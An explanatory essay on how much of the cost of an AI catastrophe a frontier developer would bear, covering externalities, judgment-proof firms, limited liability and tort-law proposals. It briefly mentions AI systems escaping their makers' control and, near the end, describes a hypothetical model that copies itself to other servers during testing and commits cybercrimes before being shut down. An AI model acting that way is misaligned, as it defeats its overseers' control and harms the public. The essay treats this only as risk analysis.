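# How much of the risk of an AI catastrophe falls on the company that causes it

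## What it means for a developer to bear the cost of a catastrophe

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are companies that train the most capable general AI models. Many researchers, and the heads of several of these companies, think advanced models could cause a catastrophe, either because someone uses one to design a virus or because a system more capable than its makers escapes their control. The damage could far exceed what any company owns, so if a developer's decisions about how fast to build, how much to test and when to release led to a catastrophe, the developer would bear only part of the loss and everyone else would bear the rest.

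People disagree about how much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on the developer that caused it. Some say almost none would. Others answer that a large company has plenty to lose, or that its leaders would die along with everyone else. Another argument is that competition between developers cancels any restraint that the prospect of these losses creates. All of these claims are about the size of the developer's share of the harm, so it helps to define that share first.

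Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those who decide on the activity that causes it. The usual example is pollution. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, describes a factory whose owner counts the direct costs of production but not the health bills of people living near the smokestack or the tourism lost because of the smoke. The private cost is therefore lower than the total cost to society, and the factory produces too much. Internalizing a cost means making the decision-maker bear it.

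Unlike smoke, a catastrophe may never happen, so a closer comparison is a householder getting rid of a heap of dry branches. A haulier would take them away for $200, while a bonfire is free. The fire has a 1 in 1,000 chance of spreading and causing $1 million of damage: $50,000 to the householder's own shed and fence, and $950,000 to the neighbours' houses. The bonfire therefore causes $1,000 of damage on average, and the street as a whole is better off if the householder pays the haulier. But if nobody can sue, the householder's own average loss is only $50, which is less than the haulier's fee. The internalized share, the fraction of the total cost that the decision-maker would bear, is 5%.

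Suppose that the neighbours can sue and will win in full. If everything the householder owns comes to $300,000, the householder's share rises to 30% and the average loss to $300. That is more than the haulier's fee, so the householder hires the haulier. If the householder owns only $150,000, the average loss is $150 and the bonfire is the cheaper choice again, even though the law is the same. A share well below 100% can therefore be enough to change a decision if the precaution is cheap, and the share depends on wealth as well as legal rules. Lawyers call an injurer judgment-proof if its assets and insurance are too small to pay the full damages. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that large firms can be judgment-proof too, since insolvency limits their liability, but that for a firm with considerable assets this only matters in a large catastrophe.

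Helbling describes two standard remedies for externalities: Arthur Pigou's 1920 proposal to tax polluters for the harm they do to others, and Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that the parties can sometimes strike a bargain themselves. Bargaining requires clear property rights, low negotiation costs and no important difference in what the parties know. An AI catastrophe might kill about eight billion people, who know much less about the models than the developers do, so private bargaining is unrealistic. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence (2026)* argues that firms therefore capture the gains from frontier development while leaving the costs of catastrophic risk out of their decisions about release and scaling. This argument identifies a gap between the costs firms consider and the costs they impose, but measuring that gap requires more care about whose losses to count.

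### The company, its shareholders and the people who decide

A company can lose its money, customers and licences, and can eventually cease to exist. Its shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's remaining debts. An investor whose shares are worth $10,000 loses at most $10,000, whether the company owes $20 billion or $20 trillion. The leaders and staff, who make the decisions, can lose their jobs, their shares, their reputations and, in the worst case, their lives.

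The losses to the world, a company's owners and its chief executive can differ enormously. If a catastrophe costs the world $16 trillion and wipes out a company worth $1 trillion, the owners together bear about 6% of the harm. A chief executive who owns 1% of the company loses $10 billion in shares, or about 0.06% of the harm. Yet those shares may be nearly everything the executive has, and the prospect of losing them could weigh heavily. The internalized share measures how much of the cost is left to other people, not how much the decision-maker fears the catastrophe.

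Trout also asks whether Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. Trout's intuition is that they would not, and Trout infers that their decisions depend on much more than their companies' current assets. This is an intuition, not evidence, but it is a good reason not to treat a figure for the company as a figure for the person running it.

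### A formula for the company's share

The company's internalized share, *s*, is:

**s = min(πL + F, V) / L**

- *L* is the total harm, in dollars, to everyone.
- *π* (pi) is the fraction of that harm that the law would make the company pay. It is low if victims cannot prove what caused their losses, or if the law does not compensate the kind of loss they suffered.
- *F* is the value the company would lose without any court judgment, because customers leave, regulators withdraw licences or its reputation collapses.
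- *V* is everything its owners can lose.

The "min" means "take the smaller of the two". The owners lose the legal bill plus the lost business, until they have nothing left.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes a similar idea with a single quantity, the "priced liability wedge", which is the degree to which unverified risk affects a firm's profits, whether through legal enforcement, insurance requirements, disclosure rules or reputational penalties. Here it is more useful to keep *π* and *F* separate, because a company could escape one and suffer the other.

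*V* should include more than the cash and buildings a company holds today. Trout criticises the simplest model of judgment-proof firms because it counts current monetary assets but ignores future profits, the privileges a firm might lose in bankruptcy, and anything its owners value besides money. For a listed company, stock market value is a reasonable estimate of *V* because it includes going-concern value, the part of the company's worth that comes from the profits investors expect. The formula still leaves out what owners value besides money.

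Suppose that *V* is $1 trillion, that the company would lose $200 billion of business after any serious disaster, and that the law would make it pay 2% of a $16 trillion harm. The legal bill is $320 billion, the total loss is $520 billion, and *s* is a little over 3%. If the law required 5%, the legal bill would be $800 billion, which together with the lost business would leave the company worth nothing. Stricter law would not raise *s* any further, because the owners would be equally ruined whether a court awarded half the damages or all of them.

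The same cap means that once a disaster is large enough to ruin the company, making it ten times larger costs the owners nothing more. A company that would lose everything in a $16 trillion catastrophe therefore has no financial reason to spend money on keeping it from becoming a $160 trillion one.

The share *s* also does not measure how much money reaches the victims. If customers desert the company, its owners lose value but the injured receive none of it. Because *F* includes such losses, it can exceed the harm when the harm is modest. In the example above, $200 billion of lost business would be ten times the harm from a $20 billion accident. The formula then gives a number above one, which is best read as a share of 100%, meaning that the company has at least as much at stake as the harm is worth.

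### Three sizes of harm

Trout estimates that commercial insurance could cover at most about $20 billion for a single company, based on the largest property and casualty policies, such as those for airlines and nuclear operators. Individual policies reach the low billions of dollars, and companies that hold several may be covered for the low tens of billions. This is not a prediction of how much damage an AI accident would do.

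The larger sizes include deaths, which economists price with the value of a statistical life, the amount per life saved implied by people's choices about small risks of death. In an example from Viscusi (2023), *The global COVID-19 mortality cost report card*, each of 10,000 people faces a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, so on average one of them will die. If each would pay $900 to remove the risk, the group would pay $9 million to prevent one death, which is the value of a statistical life. This figure reflects what people would pay to remove a small risk, so it does not mean that anyone in the group has agreed to die for $9 million.

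The economist Charles Jones applies this measure to AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The value used in US policy is about $10 million, which implies paying 1% of that, or $100,000 a person, to avoid a 1% risk of death. This is more than a year of US output per person, which is about $85,000, but it protects the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more. If anything, $10 million is now low. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. However, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency has stopped putting a money value on the lives saved by cutting two air pollutants, saying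 that its earlier valuations were too uncertain.

In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (October 2020), the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16.1 trillion, about 90% of a year's US output. The largest part is $7.6 trillion of output that the Congressional Budget Office expected the country to lose over a decade. Premature deaths account for $4.4 trillion, lasting illness among survivors for $2.6 trillion, and anxiety and depression for $1.6 trillion. The calculation is in their *Appendix to "The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus"*. For deaths, they forecast 450,000 from the virus, added 40% for extra deaths from other causes, and multiplied the total of about 625,000 by a deliberately cautious $7 million per death.

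The $16 trillion estimate of Covid's cost to the US is a forecast made before any vaccine was in general use, and deaths later exceeded the number it assumed. Viscusi counts about 1.12 million reported US deaths by January 1, 2023, and values them at $12.7 trillion, using $11.4 million a life. Substituting that sum for the forecast cost of deaths, and leaving out lost output entirely, still gives a total of about $16.9 trillion. Viscusi notes that adjusting for the victims' ages would cut the cost of the deaths by about half, which would lower that total to about $10.5 trillion, before adding back any lost output. Sixteen trillion dollars is therefore still reasonable as an order of magnitude, but it covers only the US. Viscusi puts the worldwide cost of the deaths alone at $29.4 trillion, so a company that caused an equally severe worldwide catastrophe would bear a smaller share of the cost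 than the US figure implies.

**The death of everyone** would be a loss of $82,000 trillion, at $10 million per person. The Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a projected world population of 8.2 billion for July 2026.

That total is too high in one respect, because the US value reflects US incomes and people with less money can pay less for safety. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) estimates a world average of $3.76 million, against $13.4 million for the United States, both in international dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries. With the world average, the total falls to about $31,000 trillion.

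The figure is too low in another respect, because it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Jones's main calculation also gives future generations no value. In a variation, he adds one future population the size of today's and values each life in it at twice the remaining life of an average American now, because a newborn has more years ahead than a 40-year-old. That triples the value at stake. Counting many future generations would give a far larger number.

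The method itself is also a problem, because people reveal the value of a statistical life when they deal with small risks, typically around one in 10,000. Viscusi warns that this value does not describe what they would pay to escape certain death or accept in return for it. Even a 1% risk is a hundred times larger than the typical case. The price of extinction is too imprecise for even its first digit to mean much, so it is best read as a rough way to compare a chance of everyone dying with other costs.

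### The ceiling for a company worth $1 trillion

The maximum *s* is *V*/*L*, or 100% if *V* is larger than *L*. A value of $1 trillion is a round number somewhat below the market values of the largest listed developers.

| Harm | Total cost (*L*) | Most the company could bear | Ceiling on *s* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limit of commercial insurance (Trout) | $20 billion | $20 billion | up to 100% |
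| COVID-19 in the United States (Cutler and Summers) | about $16 trillion | $1 trillion | about 6% |
| Death of everyone, at $10 million a life | about $82,000 trillion | $1 trillion | about 0.001% |

Using the world average value of a life raises the extinction figure to about 0.003%. Using Jones's tripled value with the US price lowers it to about 0.0004%. A company worth $4 trillion could bear four times as much in the two larger cases, or about 25% and 0.005%. The cost of extinction is very uncertain, but the estimate would have to be thousands of times too high before the company's share became substantial.

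These figures are ceilings because they assume that the company bears the entire harm in the $20 billion case and that its owners lose every dollar in the larger cases, neither of which has to happen. If the courts find the company not liable and its customers stay, *s* is close to zero however large the harm. Customers have more reason to leave when a product hurts its own users than when it hurts strangers, so Trout expects market pressure to do less to prevent accidents that harm bystanders. If everyone died, there would be no court to hold the company liable. Even a company that loses in court may pay much less than *L*. Viscusi observes that the value of a statistical life is generally about ten times a worker's lifetime earnings and usually exceeds what courts award for a wrongful death.

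A developer also has to decide before it knows whether a catastrophe will happen, so the losses to society and to its owners both have to be multiplied by the probability. If each life is valued at $10 million, a 1% chance that everyone dies has an expected cost of $820 trillion. The owners of the $1 trillion company face an expected financial loss of at most $10 billion from the same risk.

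## The view that developers bear almost none of the cost

The view that developers bear almost none of the cost of a catastrophe rests on the gap between $820 trillion and $10 billion. Its main proponent is Gabriel Weil, a specialist in tort law, which covers lawsuits over injuries that do not arise from a broken contract. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues that "most of the expected harm from AI systems comes in truly catastrophic scenarios", where nobody could compensate the victims. Even a very unlikely disaster can account for most of the expected harm if it is large enough.

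Weil calls these losses "practically non-compensable". In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he explains that the term covers extinction, after which nobody could sue, and disasters so disruptive that the courts stop working. It also covers disasters that leave the courts intact but cost more than the company and its insurers could pay. His example is an AI system that kills a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million a life. He puts the limit of current insurance policies at around $10 billion, which would pay for about 1,000 deaths.

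In the same interview, Weil imagines a system with a 0.01% chance of killing a million people and a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. These probabilities are illustrative. At $10 million a life, the first risk has an expected cost of $1 billion and the second $82 billion. The owners of a $1 trillion company could lose at most $1 trillion in either disaster, so their expected loss from both risks is about $101 million, or 0.1% of the expected harm.

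Friedman (2025) similarly argues in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* that a developer's liability is in effect capped at its ability to pay, which gives it too little reason to be careful and leaves victims without full compensation. The Future of Life Institute also warns in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) that a single failure could do harm that "no victim, deployer, or insurer can absorb".

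### The judgment-proof problem

The economic theory behind this view is much older than modern AI. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) begins with an injurer who has $30,000 and could cause an accident that leads to a $100,000 judgment. The injurer can lose only $30,000, so they have no more reason to prevent this accident than one that leads to a $30,000 judgment.

Shavell then builds a model of how much care such an injurer takes. Let *x* be the cost of care and *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, though each extra dollar of care reduces it by less than the one before. As before, *L* is the harm and *V* is what the owners can lose. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

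**x + p(x)L**

Now suppose that the company is strictly liable, meaning that it must pay for any harm it causes even if it was careful, and that it cares only about its average financial result. It minimises:

**x + p(x)V**

If *V* is smaller than *L*, the company spends too little on care. Society benefits from another dollar of care as long as it reduces the expected harm by more than a dollar, but the company benefits only if it reduces the owners' expected loss by more than a dollar. Shavell shows that care rises with the injurer's assets, and that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care.

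In Weil's case of a million deaths, with a harm of $10 trillion and a developer with $1 trillion to lose, suppose a precaution would cut the chance of the disaster from 2% to 1%. The expected harm to society would fall from $200 billion to $100 billion, but the owners' expected loss would fall only from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the company will not spend more than $10 billion on the precaution. If the precaution is a long delay for testing that costs $30 billion, the company will skip it, although taking it would leave society as a whole, including the company, $70 billion better off.

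The company may also take on activities that it should avoid altogether. In Shavell's example, an electric utility builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, because the utility has only $100 million to lose. The developer above would gain from releasing its model without the precaution if it expected to earn more than $20 billion, even though the expected harm is $200 billion.

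However, a release can also bring large benefits to people other than the developer. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a model that helps some attackers break into computer systems but helps defenders even more. If a release earned the developer $30 billion and was worth another $300 billion to everyone else, it would be worthwhile despite $200 billion of expected harm. Such benefits don't change the share of the harm that the developer bears, but they mean that a small share does not prove there is too much AI development. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that governments should subsidize these benefits and still make developers pay for the harm.

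Full insurance would remove much of the problem, because the premium would reflect the whole expected harm. But a judgment-proof company has little reason to buy it. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would go toward losses the injurer would not otherwise have to pay. If the developer could buy a $10 trillion policy, 90% of the premium would protect victims and only 10% would protect the owners. Shavell finds that an injurer who cares only about the average financial result would buy no cover.

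#### Negligence makes the problem milder

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it was careless. Shavell finds that when an injurer cannot pay in full, this rule often leads it to take more care than strict liability would, because taking enough care removes the liability completely instead of just making an accident less likely.

Suppose the precaution in the example costs $15 billion and a court would find a developer negligent for skipping it. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the owners $10 billion, so they skip it. Under negligence, it saves them the entire $20 billion they would otherwise expect to lose, so they take it. They would still skip it if it cost $30 billion, because that is more than their expected loss. Negligence doubles the most the company will spend, but that is still only a fifth of what the precaution is worth to society.

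Ramakrishnan uses the same reasoning to argue for negligence over strict liability in cases of mass harm from AI. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm. Its most comprehensive safety programme costs $200 million and cuts the risk from 2% to 0.1%, which reduces expected harm by $3.8 billion. He says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt this programme. But the developer's expected loss with no precautions is 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $200 million. Negligence could give it a financial reason to adopt a cheaper programme in the same example, which costs $50 million and cuts the risk to 0.5%, if the court treated that as enough to avoid liability.

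The advantage of negligence also depends on Shavell's assumption that care is effort, not spending. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that strict liability induces more care than negligence if care costs money, as it usually does for a company. If the company is ruined, its owners lose nothing by having spent money on safety, because a court would have taken that money anyway. But with a 1% or 2% chance of ruin, a dollar of safety spending still costs the owners 99 or 98 cents on average, so this effect does very little to close the gap between $10 billion and $100 billion.

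### Limited liability and the appeal of risk

If the developer pays out its full $1 trillion after a $10 trillion disaster, $9 trillion of harm remains. Limited liability prevents the victims from collecting that amount from the shareholders, so the victims, their insurers and any government that helps them bear the loss.

Shareholders' losses are limited and their gains are not, so a riskier plan can be better for them even when it is much worse overall. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. Each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the damage would be $1 trillion with the first and $5 trillion with the second, which is also more profitable if nothing goes wrong. Under strict liability, the company's expected loss is just under $10 billion in both cases, because either disaster would ruin it. If the second release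 earns an extra $5 billion on average, the owners keep that gain, while other people's expected losses rise by $40 billion.

Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, describe it as generally acknowledged that limited liability encourages risk. They say the usual response is to accept this in exchange for raising capital efficiently. LoPucki (2026), in *Against Limited Liability*, rejects that bargain for injuries to outsiders. He cites Michael Simkovic's estimate that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto third parties in 2017, about 20% of US output. That figure covers the whole economy, so it indicates the scale of the practice but not AI's part in it.

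LoPucki also points out that owners can choose how much to put at risk. No general US law requires a company to hold a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance. A parent company can therefore run a dangerous operation through a subsidiary with little money, take the profits out as dividends and abandon the subsidiary if there is a disaster. In that case *V* is the value of the subsidiary, not the whole group, and the internalized share could be well below the ceilings for a $1 trillion company. LoPucki lists AI among the technologies that could make this problem worse, but gives no example of an AI company structured this way.

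LoPucki accepts two good arguments for limited liability. If each shareholder could owe a company's entire debt, someone who had invested a few hundred dollars could owe billions. Investing in many companies would then be dangerous, and some investors would have to keep track of how rich the other shareholders were. These are reasons to keep the rule, but they do not reduce the $9 trillion cost to other people.

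### Extinction and government rescue

Liability changes a company's behaviour only if the company expects that it might have to pay damages, and no company could pay them after extinction. The threat of damages would therefore have no effect on the risk of extinction, whether the law set them at $10 million or $10 billion a death. The same is true of a disaster that destroys the legal system but leaves survivors.

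Even if the courts survive, a company facing damages that would bankrupt it "has no further reason to care about additional increases in the potential harm", as Weil writes in *Your AI Breaks It?* Making several companies liable together would help only a little. According to one reply in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's longer article, it would raise the most that victims could recover by less than a factor of ten. If a $1 trillion company caused an $82,000 trillion loss, even a factor of ten would raise the share victims could recover only from about 0.001% to 0.01%. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay, after smaller accidents, for the larger ones they risked.

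The owners would lose their shares and their lives in an extinction whatever the law said. Weil concedes this in the AXRP interview, but says that people do not feel their own death as much as they would feel the full harm of killing eight billion people and ending civilisation. The law cannot add to the loss the owners already face, so only their fear of dying is left to deter them.

For smaller catastrophes, the prospect of a government rescue could lower the developer's share further. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that governments cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help. Once the disaster had happened, a government would have strong reasons to break such a promise. Friedman suggests that one reason to rescue an AI company is that it might be the one best placed to prevent further harm,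 and that its staff and technology might go to a less careful competitor or a foreign rival if it failed.

Suppose the owners in the $10 trillion example expect an even chance of a rescue that would leave them with 60% of the company's value. If the disaster happens, they lose $1 trillion without a rescue or $400 billion with one, an average of $700 billion. The precaution is then worth $7 billion to them instead of $10 billion, and their expected share of the harm falls from 10% to 7%.

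The size of this effect depends on who the government rescues. If it kept the company running but wiped out the shareholders, their share of the loss would not change. Helping victims would save the owners money only if it reduced what the victims could claim from the company. A rescue weakens the owners' incentives only to the extent that they expect to keep something they would otherwise lose. In an extinction there could be no rescue, and Trout notes that governments, like companies, are judgment-proof against existential risks.

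### How much depends on the size of the harm

The claim that developers bear almost none of the cost is true only of very large harms. Friedman gives Hurricane Katrina, which caused an estimated $125 billion of damage, as an example of a harm that probably no single AI company could pay for. But a company worth $1 trillion is worth eight times that. It might struggle to raise the cash quickly, but its owners' stake is large enough for them to bear the full cost.

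For this reason, Weil's claim that most of the expected harm cannot be compensated depends heavily on the probability of extinction. Suppose a $1 trillion developer creates a 10% chance of a $20 billion accident, for which the law would make it pay in full, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of the $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $2 billion from the first and $1 billion from the second, and the owners' expected loss is up to $2.1 billion, or 70% of the total. Adding a one in a million chance of extinction raises the expected harm to $85 billion but hardly changes the owners' expected loss, so their share drops to about 2.5%. Two people who agree about everything else can therefore disagree about whether developers bear most of the expected cost or almost none of it, if one thinks extinction is impossible and the other gives it a one in a million chance.

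The calculations also assume that decision-makers care only about money. Ramakrishnan admits that real defendants may be less rational than such models assume, but thinks the assumption of rational self-interest is strongest for sophisticated companies. But self-interest includes more than money. Shavell himself observes that fear of prison might restrain people who would not take enough care if only their assets were at stake.

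*Adam Smith Meets AI Doomers*, an essay by an economist who wrote a free-market textbook, gives a reason to expect that concern for others will do little to restrain AI developers. The economist asks students to imagine seeing news of an earthquake that has killed more than 100,000 people in an unfamiliar country, and then accidentally cutting off the tip of a little finger. The students admit that if they called their mother, upset, and she asked what was wrong, they would mention the finger. The essay concludes that people care much less about distant strangers than about themselves, and that markets will not correct the risk of extinction from AI. But the students' answers are weak evidence about how an executive would treat that risk, because extinction would also kill the executive and the executive's family. One commenter on the essay similarly argues that a chief executive who wants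 to live and expects the technology to be deadly has a reason to stop building it, and that a chief executive controls the company's spending, while an employee who quits may achieve nothing because the company will hire a replacement.

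## The view that large developers have enough to lose

The judgment-proof problem disappears if a company can pay for all the harm it might cause. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI products, argues that the largest developers can pay for any accident small enough to insure commercially. He estimates that a single company can insure at most $20 billion, so the argument applies to developers that could pay that much. Such a developer could pay for a very large industrial accident, but a $1 trillion accident might still ruin it.

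### Who could pay $20 billion

On this view, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily have enough to lose. Each has net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) and annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, and a market value of more than $1 trillion. Trout thinks any one of these facts is nearly enough to show this. A $20 billion bill is only 2% of the value of a company worth $1 trillion.

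Trout expects small developers to fail the test. In mid-2025, investors valued Imbue at about $1 billion and Mistral at about $6 billion. Such companies mostly own algorithms, brands and know-how, which are hard to sell after a bankruptcy, and they depend on staff who can leave. California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, and in November 2023 more than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave when the board tried to remove Altman. A developer can therefore be worth billions to its owners but have very little that a court could sell to compensate victims.

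Whether Anthropic and OpenAI could cover a $20 billion bill is less clear. When Trout collected the figures, investors valued them at about $60 billion and $300 billion, but both were losing money and neither was likely to have that much in cash. They might have raised it from investors, or investors might have seen the bill and sold their shares. Trout guesses that startups will turn out to be either very judgment-proof or not at all. Both companies have grown a great deal since then, so they could now cover such a bill more easily.

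Trout is more confident about xAI, then a standalone company worth $80 billion, because it had a large supercomputer and the backing of Musk, whose fortune was about $374 billion. But limited liability protects that fortune. Musk would have had a financial reason to pay a $20 billion bill to save an $80 billion company, but not a $100 billion bill.

These answers led Trout to conclude that judgment-proofness is not the industry's main problem, which "came as a surprise". In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout had proposed making developers carry insurance for more than they could pay themselves. The newer article still recommends compulsory insurance, but mostly for other reasons. Trout works for an insurer and had little to gain from playing down judgment-proofness, which is the standard argument for compulsory insurance.

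### What owners lose when a company fails

The economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric pointed out in *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017) that when a company becomes insolvent, its owners lose its future profits as well as its current assets, whether it closes or its creditors take it over. Trout explains that this gives the company a "survival motive", whose effect on safety depends on what is most likely to bankrupt it.

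Suppose a developer holds $10 billion in assets and expects future profits worth another $90 billion. It has a 2% chance of causing a $20 billion accident. A month of extra testing would cost $50 million and cut that chance to 1%, which reduces the expected harm by $200 million. Even if the owners could lose only the $10 billion in assets, the testing would save them $100 million on average, so they would pay for it.

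When future profits are included, a company that cannot raise the other $10 billion it needs to pay the damages goes bankrupt, and its owners lose $100 billion, five times the harm. The testing is then worth $1 billion to them, so they would pay for it even if it cost $500 million, which is more than the testing is worth to society. A company can therefore take more care than is efficient when accidents are the main threat to its survival.

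But the company could also fail because a rival beats it to market. Suppose the chance of this is 20%, and a month's delay for testing raises it to 22%. Without the testing, the chance of surviving both threats is 80% times 98%, so the owners' stake is worth $78.4 billion on average. With the testing, the chance is 78% times 99%, and the stake is worth $77.2 billion. The owners lose $1.2 billion by testing, not counting the cost of the tests themselves, so they will skip it, even though a company with only its $10 billion of assets to lose would have done it. A rise of about 0.8 percentage points in the chance of commercial failure would cancel the benefit of testing.

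| Whose decision | Most they would pay for the testing |
| --- | --- |
| Society | $200 million |
| Owners who can lose only today's assets | $100 million |
| Owners who could also lose future profits, if only an accident could ruin the company | $1 billion |
| Owners who could also lose future profits, if delay could ruin it too | nothing |

The excessive care in the third row occurs only if a company worth $100 billion cannot raise $10 billion, which would be unusual. If it can raise the money, its owners lose $20 billion, which equals the harm, so they value the testing at $200 million, as society does.

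Evans and Gilpatric assume that spending on safety only makes commercial failure more likely. That is reasonable if the victims are strangers, but less so if customers will pay for a safer product. They also assume that profits cluster around one most likely result, but accept that this may be wrong for a company launching a major new product, which might succeed hugely or flop. In that case, a company's care can rise and fall as its assets grow. Trout thinks the basic contrast between the two threats still holds. Gilpatric and Butler also found in *Debt Matters* that the costs of financial distress can make a company either avoid risk or seek it, and that these costs affect even companies far from default.

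If future profits matter this much, making a company hold more cash may not make it more careful. Shavell (2005) analyses a minimum asset requirement as a remedy for companies that could not pay full damages, and Evans and Gilpatric prefer it to compulsory insurance. Trout objects that the requirement brings a company closer to failure, because it must stop operating when its assets fall below the minimum. If the developer above had to keep $9 billion, it could lose only $1 billion before it had to close, which would make it more afraid of delay.

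### Which threat a developer faces in 2026

A $20 billion judgment would not bankrupt Alphabet or Meta, and neither would a slow year in AI. The desire to survive therefore adds little to their caution about an accident of that size, and their shareholders would bear the loss.

Standalone developers look more like the last row of the table. Trout argues that they most fear falling behind, because investors may desert a startup whose growth stalls, forcing it to close or sell itself to someone more aggressive. OpenAI is no longer small, but it still depends on investors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026), its adjusted operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was $10.9 billion. For a company in that position, losing investors' confidence is a more immediate danger than a rare accident. That could change if OpenAI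 becomes reliably profitable, because it would then have more to lose from an accident and could better withstand a delay.

Some evidence from other industries indicates that a shortage of money makes companies less careful. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US firms have more spills when their cash flow is low. In two natural experiments, spills rose after firms' finances worsened and fell after they improved. Spills were also more common at firms whose sales were growing fast, perhaps because growth takes money and attention away from safety. Ohlrogge (2023), in *Down the Tubes*, followed about 350 US firms that went bankrupt and found that their illegal releases of water pollution rose by 50% as bankruptcy approached, then returned to their earlier level after the firms filed. Firms in bankruptcy still have few assets, so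 a lack of assets alone does not obviously explain why releases fell. Both studies mostly cover ordinary industrial firms and ordinary pollution, so they support expecting the same direction of effect in AI but provide little evidence of its size.

### Competition, overconfidence and a shared reputation

Trout thinks several other problems, including the race for market share, matter at least as much as judgment-proofness. In mid-2025, investors valued OpenAI at about 75 times its last annual revenue and xAI at about 800 times, which suggests they expected a very large market. A developer racing for that market compares the return on safety work with the return on everything else it could do. It wins customers if it stops its model from inventing facts, but they may never notice if it prevents an unlikely catastrophe. So a developer could bear all the harm from an accident and still hurry,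 because falling behind would cost its owners more.

As evidence that developers neglect the risk of catastrophe, Trout cites reports of rushed safety tests and OpenAI's decision to disband its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. These examples show that developers put other goals ahead of safety work in particular cases, but not how much competition was responsible.

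Overconfidence is a problem because a developer responds to the risk it believes it faces. Suppose it would have to pay for a $20 billion accident in full, and thinks the chance is 0.1% when it is really 1%. It then puts its expected loss at $20 million instead of $200 million, and undervalues precautions by a factor of ten. Trout notes that people often round very small probabilities down to zero, and that startup founders tend to be more optimistic than other people. Competition can make this worse, because when several developers estimate the same danger, the first to go ahead is probably one whose estimate was too low. Accidents this rare also give developers little feedback to correct their estimates.

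Executives also leave, and an accident with a 1% chance of happening each year has only about a 5% chance of happening during someone's five years in charge. Trout's evidence on these points is about founders and managers in general, so it gives a reason to expect overconfidence among AI developers but does not measure it.

One company's accident can also hurt its rivals. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the public and regulators turned against the whole US nuclear industry. After Fukushima in 2011, Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years. Trout expects that an AI disaster could do similar damage to every developer. If it cost the developer responsible $100 billion in future profits and its rivals $300 billion, the developer would have reason to consider only a quarter of the industry's loss.

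The same backlash would raise the responsible developer's share of the harm, because the developer would lose business whether or not it lost in court. Trout adds that a government that turns against the industry is less likely to rescue it. However, rivals might gain if customers blamed only one company and switched.

Plant owners who sued the manufacturer of the Three Mile Island reactor settled under pressure from other nuclear companies, which wanted to avoid more bad publicity. The industry also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, and a plant must belong to it to buy insurance from the industry's own insurer. Nuclear companies police each other in these ways because they share a reputation, but they began only after the accident. AI developers have a joint body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is a very long way from being able to play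 the same role.

### Whether precautions against smaller accidents prevent larger ones

The $20 billion test leaves out the harms that account for most of Weil's concern. At $10 million a life, the death of everyone would cost about four million times that amount. A company's desire to survive doesn't make up the difference, because the most it could lose (about 6% of the harm from a Covid-sized disaster and 0.001% of the harm from extinction) already includes its future profits.

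Trout accepts that nobody can buy commercial insurance against extinction, but argues that if smaller catastrophes are correlated with extinction, reducing the risk of the smaller ones should also reduce the risk of extinction. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophic accident is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Measures that contain this model might also help contain a more dangerous one.

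Suppose that a developer worth $1 trillion could buy a precaution that cuts the chance of a $20 billion accident from 2% to 1% and also removes a one-in-a-million chance of extinction. To the developer's owners, the lower accident risk is worth $200 million and the lower extinction risk is worth $1 million. If the precaution costs $150 million, the company would buy it, and everyone else would get protection worth about $82 billion without paying. But if it costs $300 million, the company would refuse, although the benefit to the world is more than 200 times the cost. And if the precaution worked only against extinction, the company would pay at most $1 million for it.

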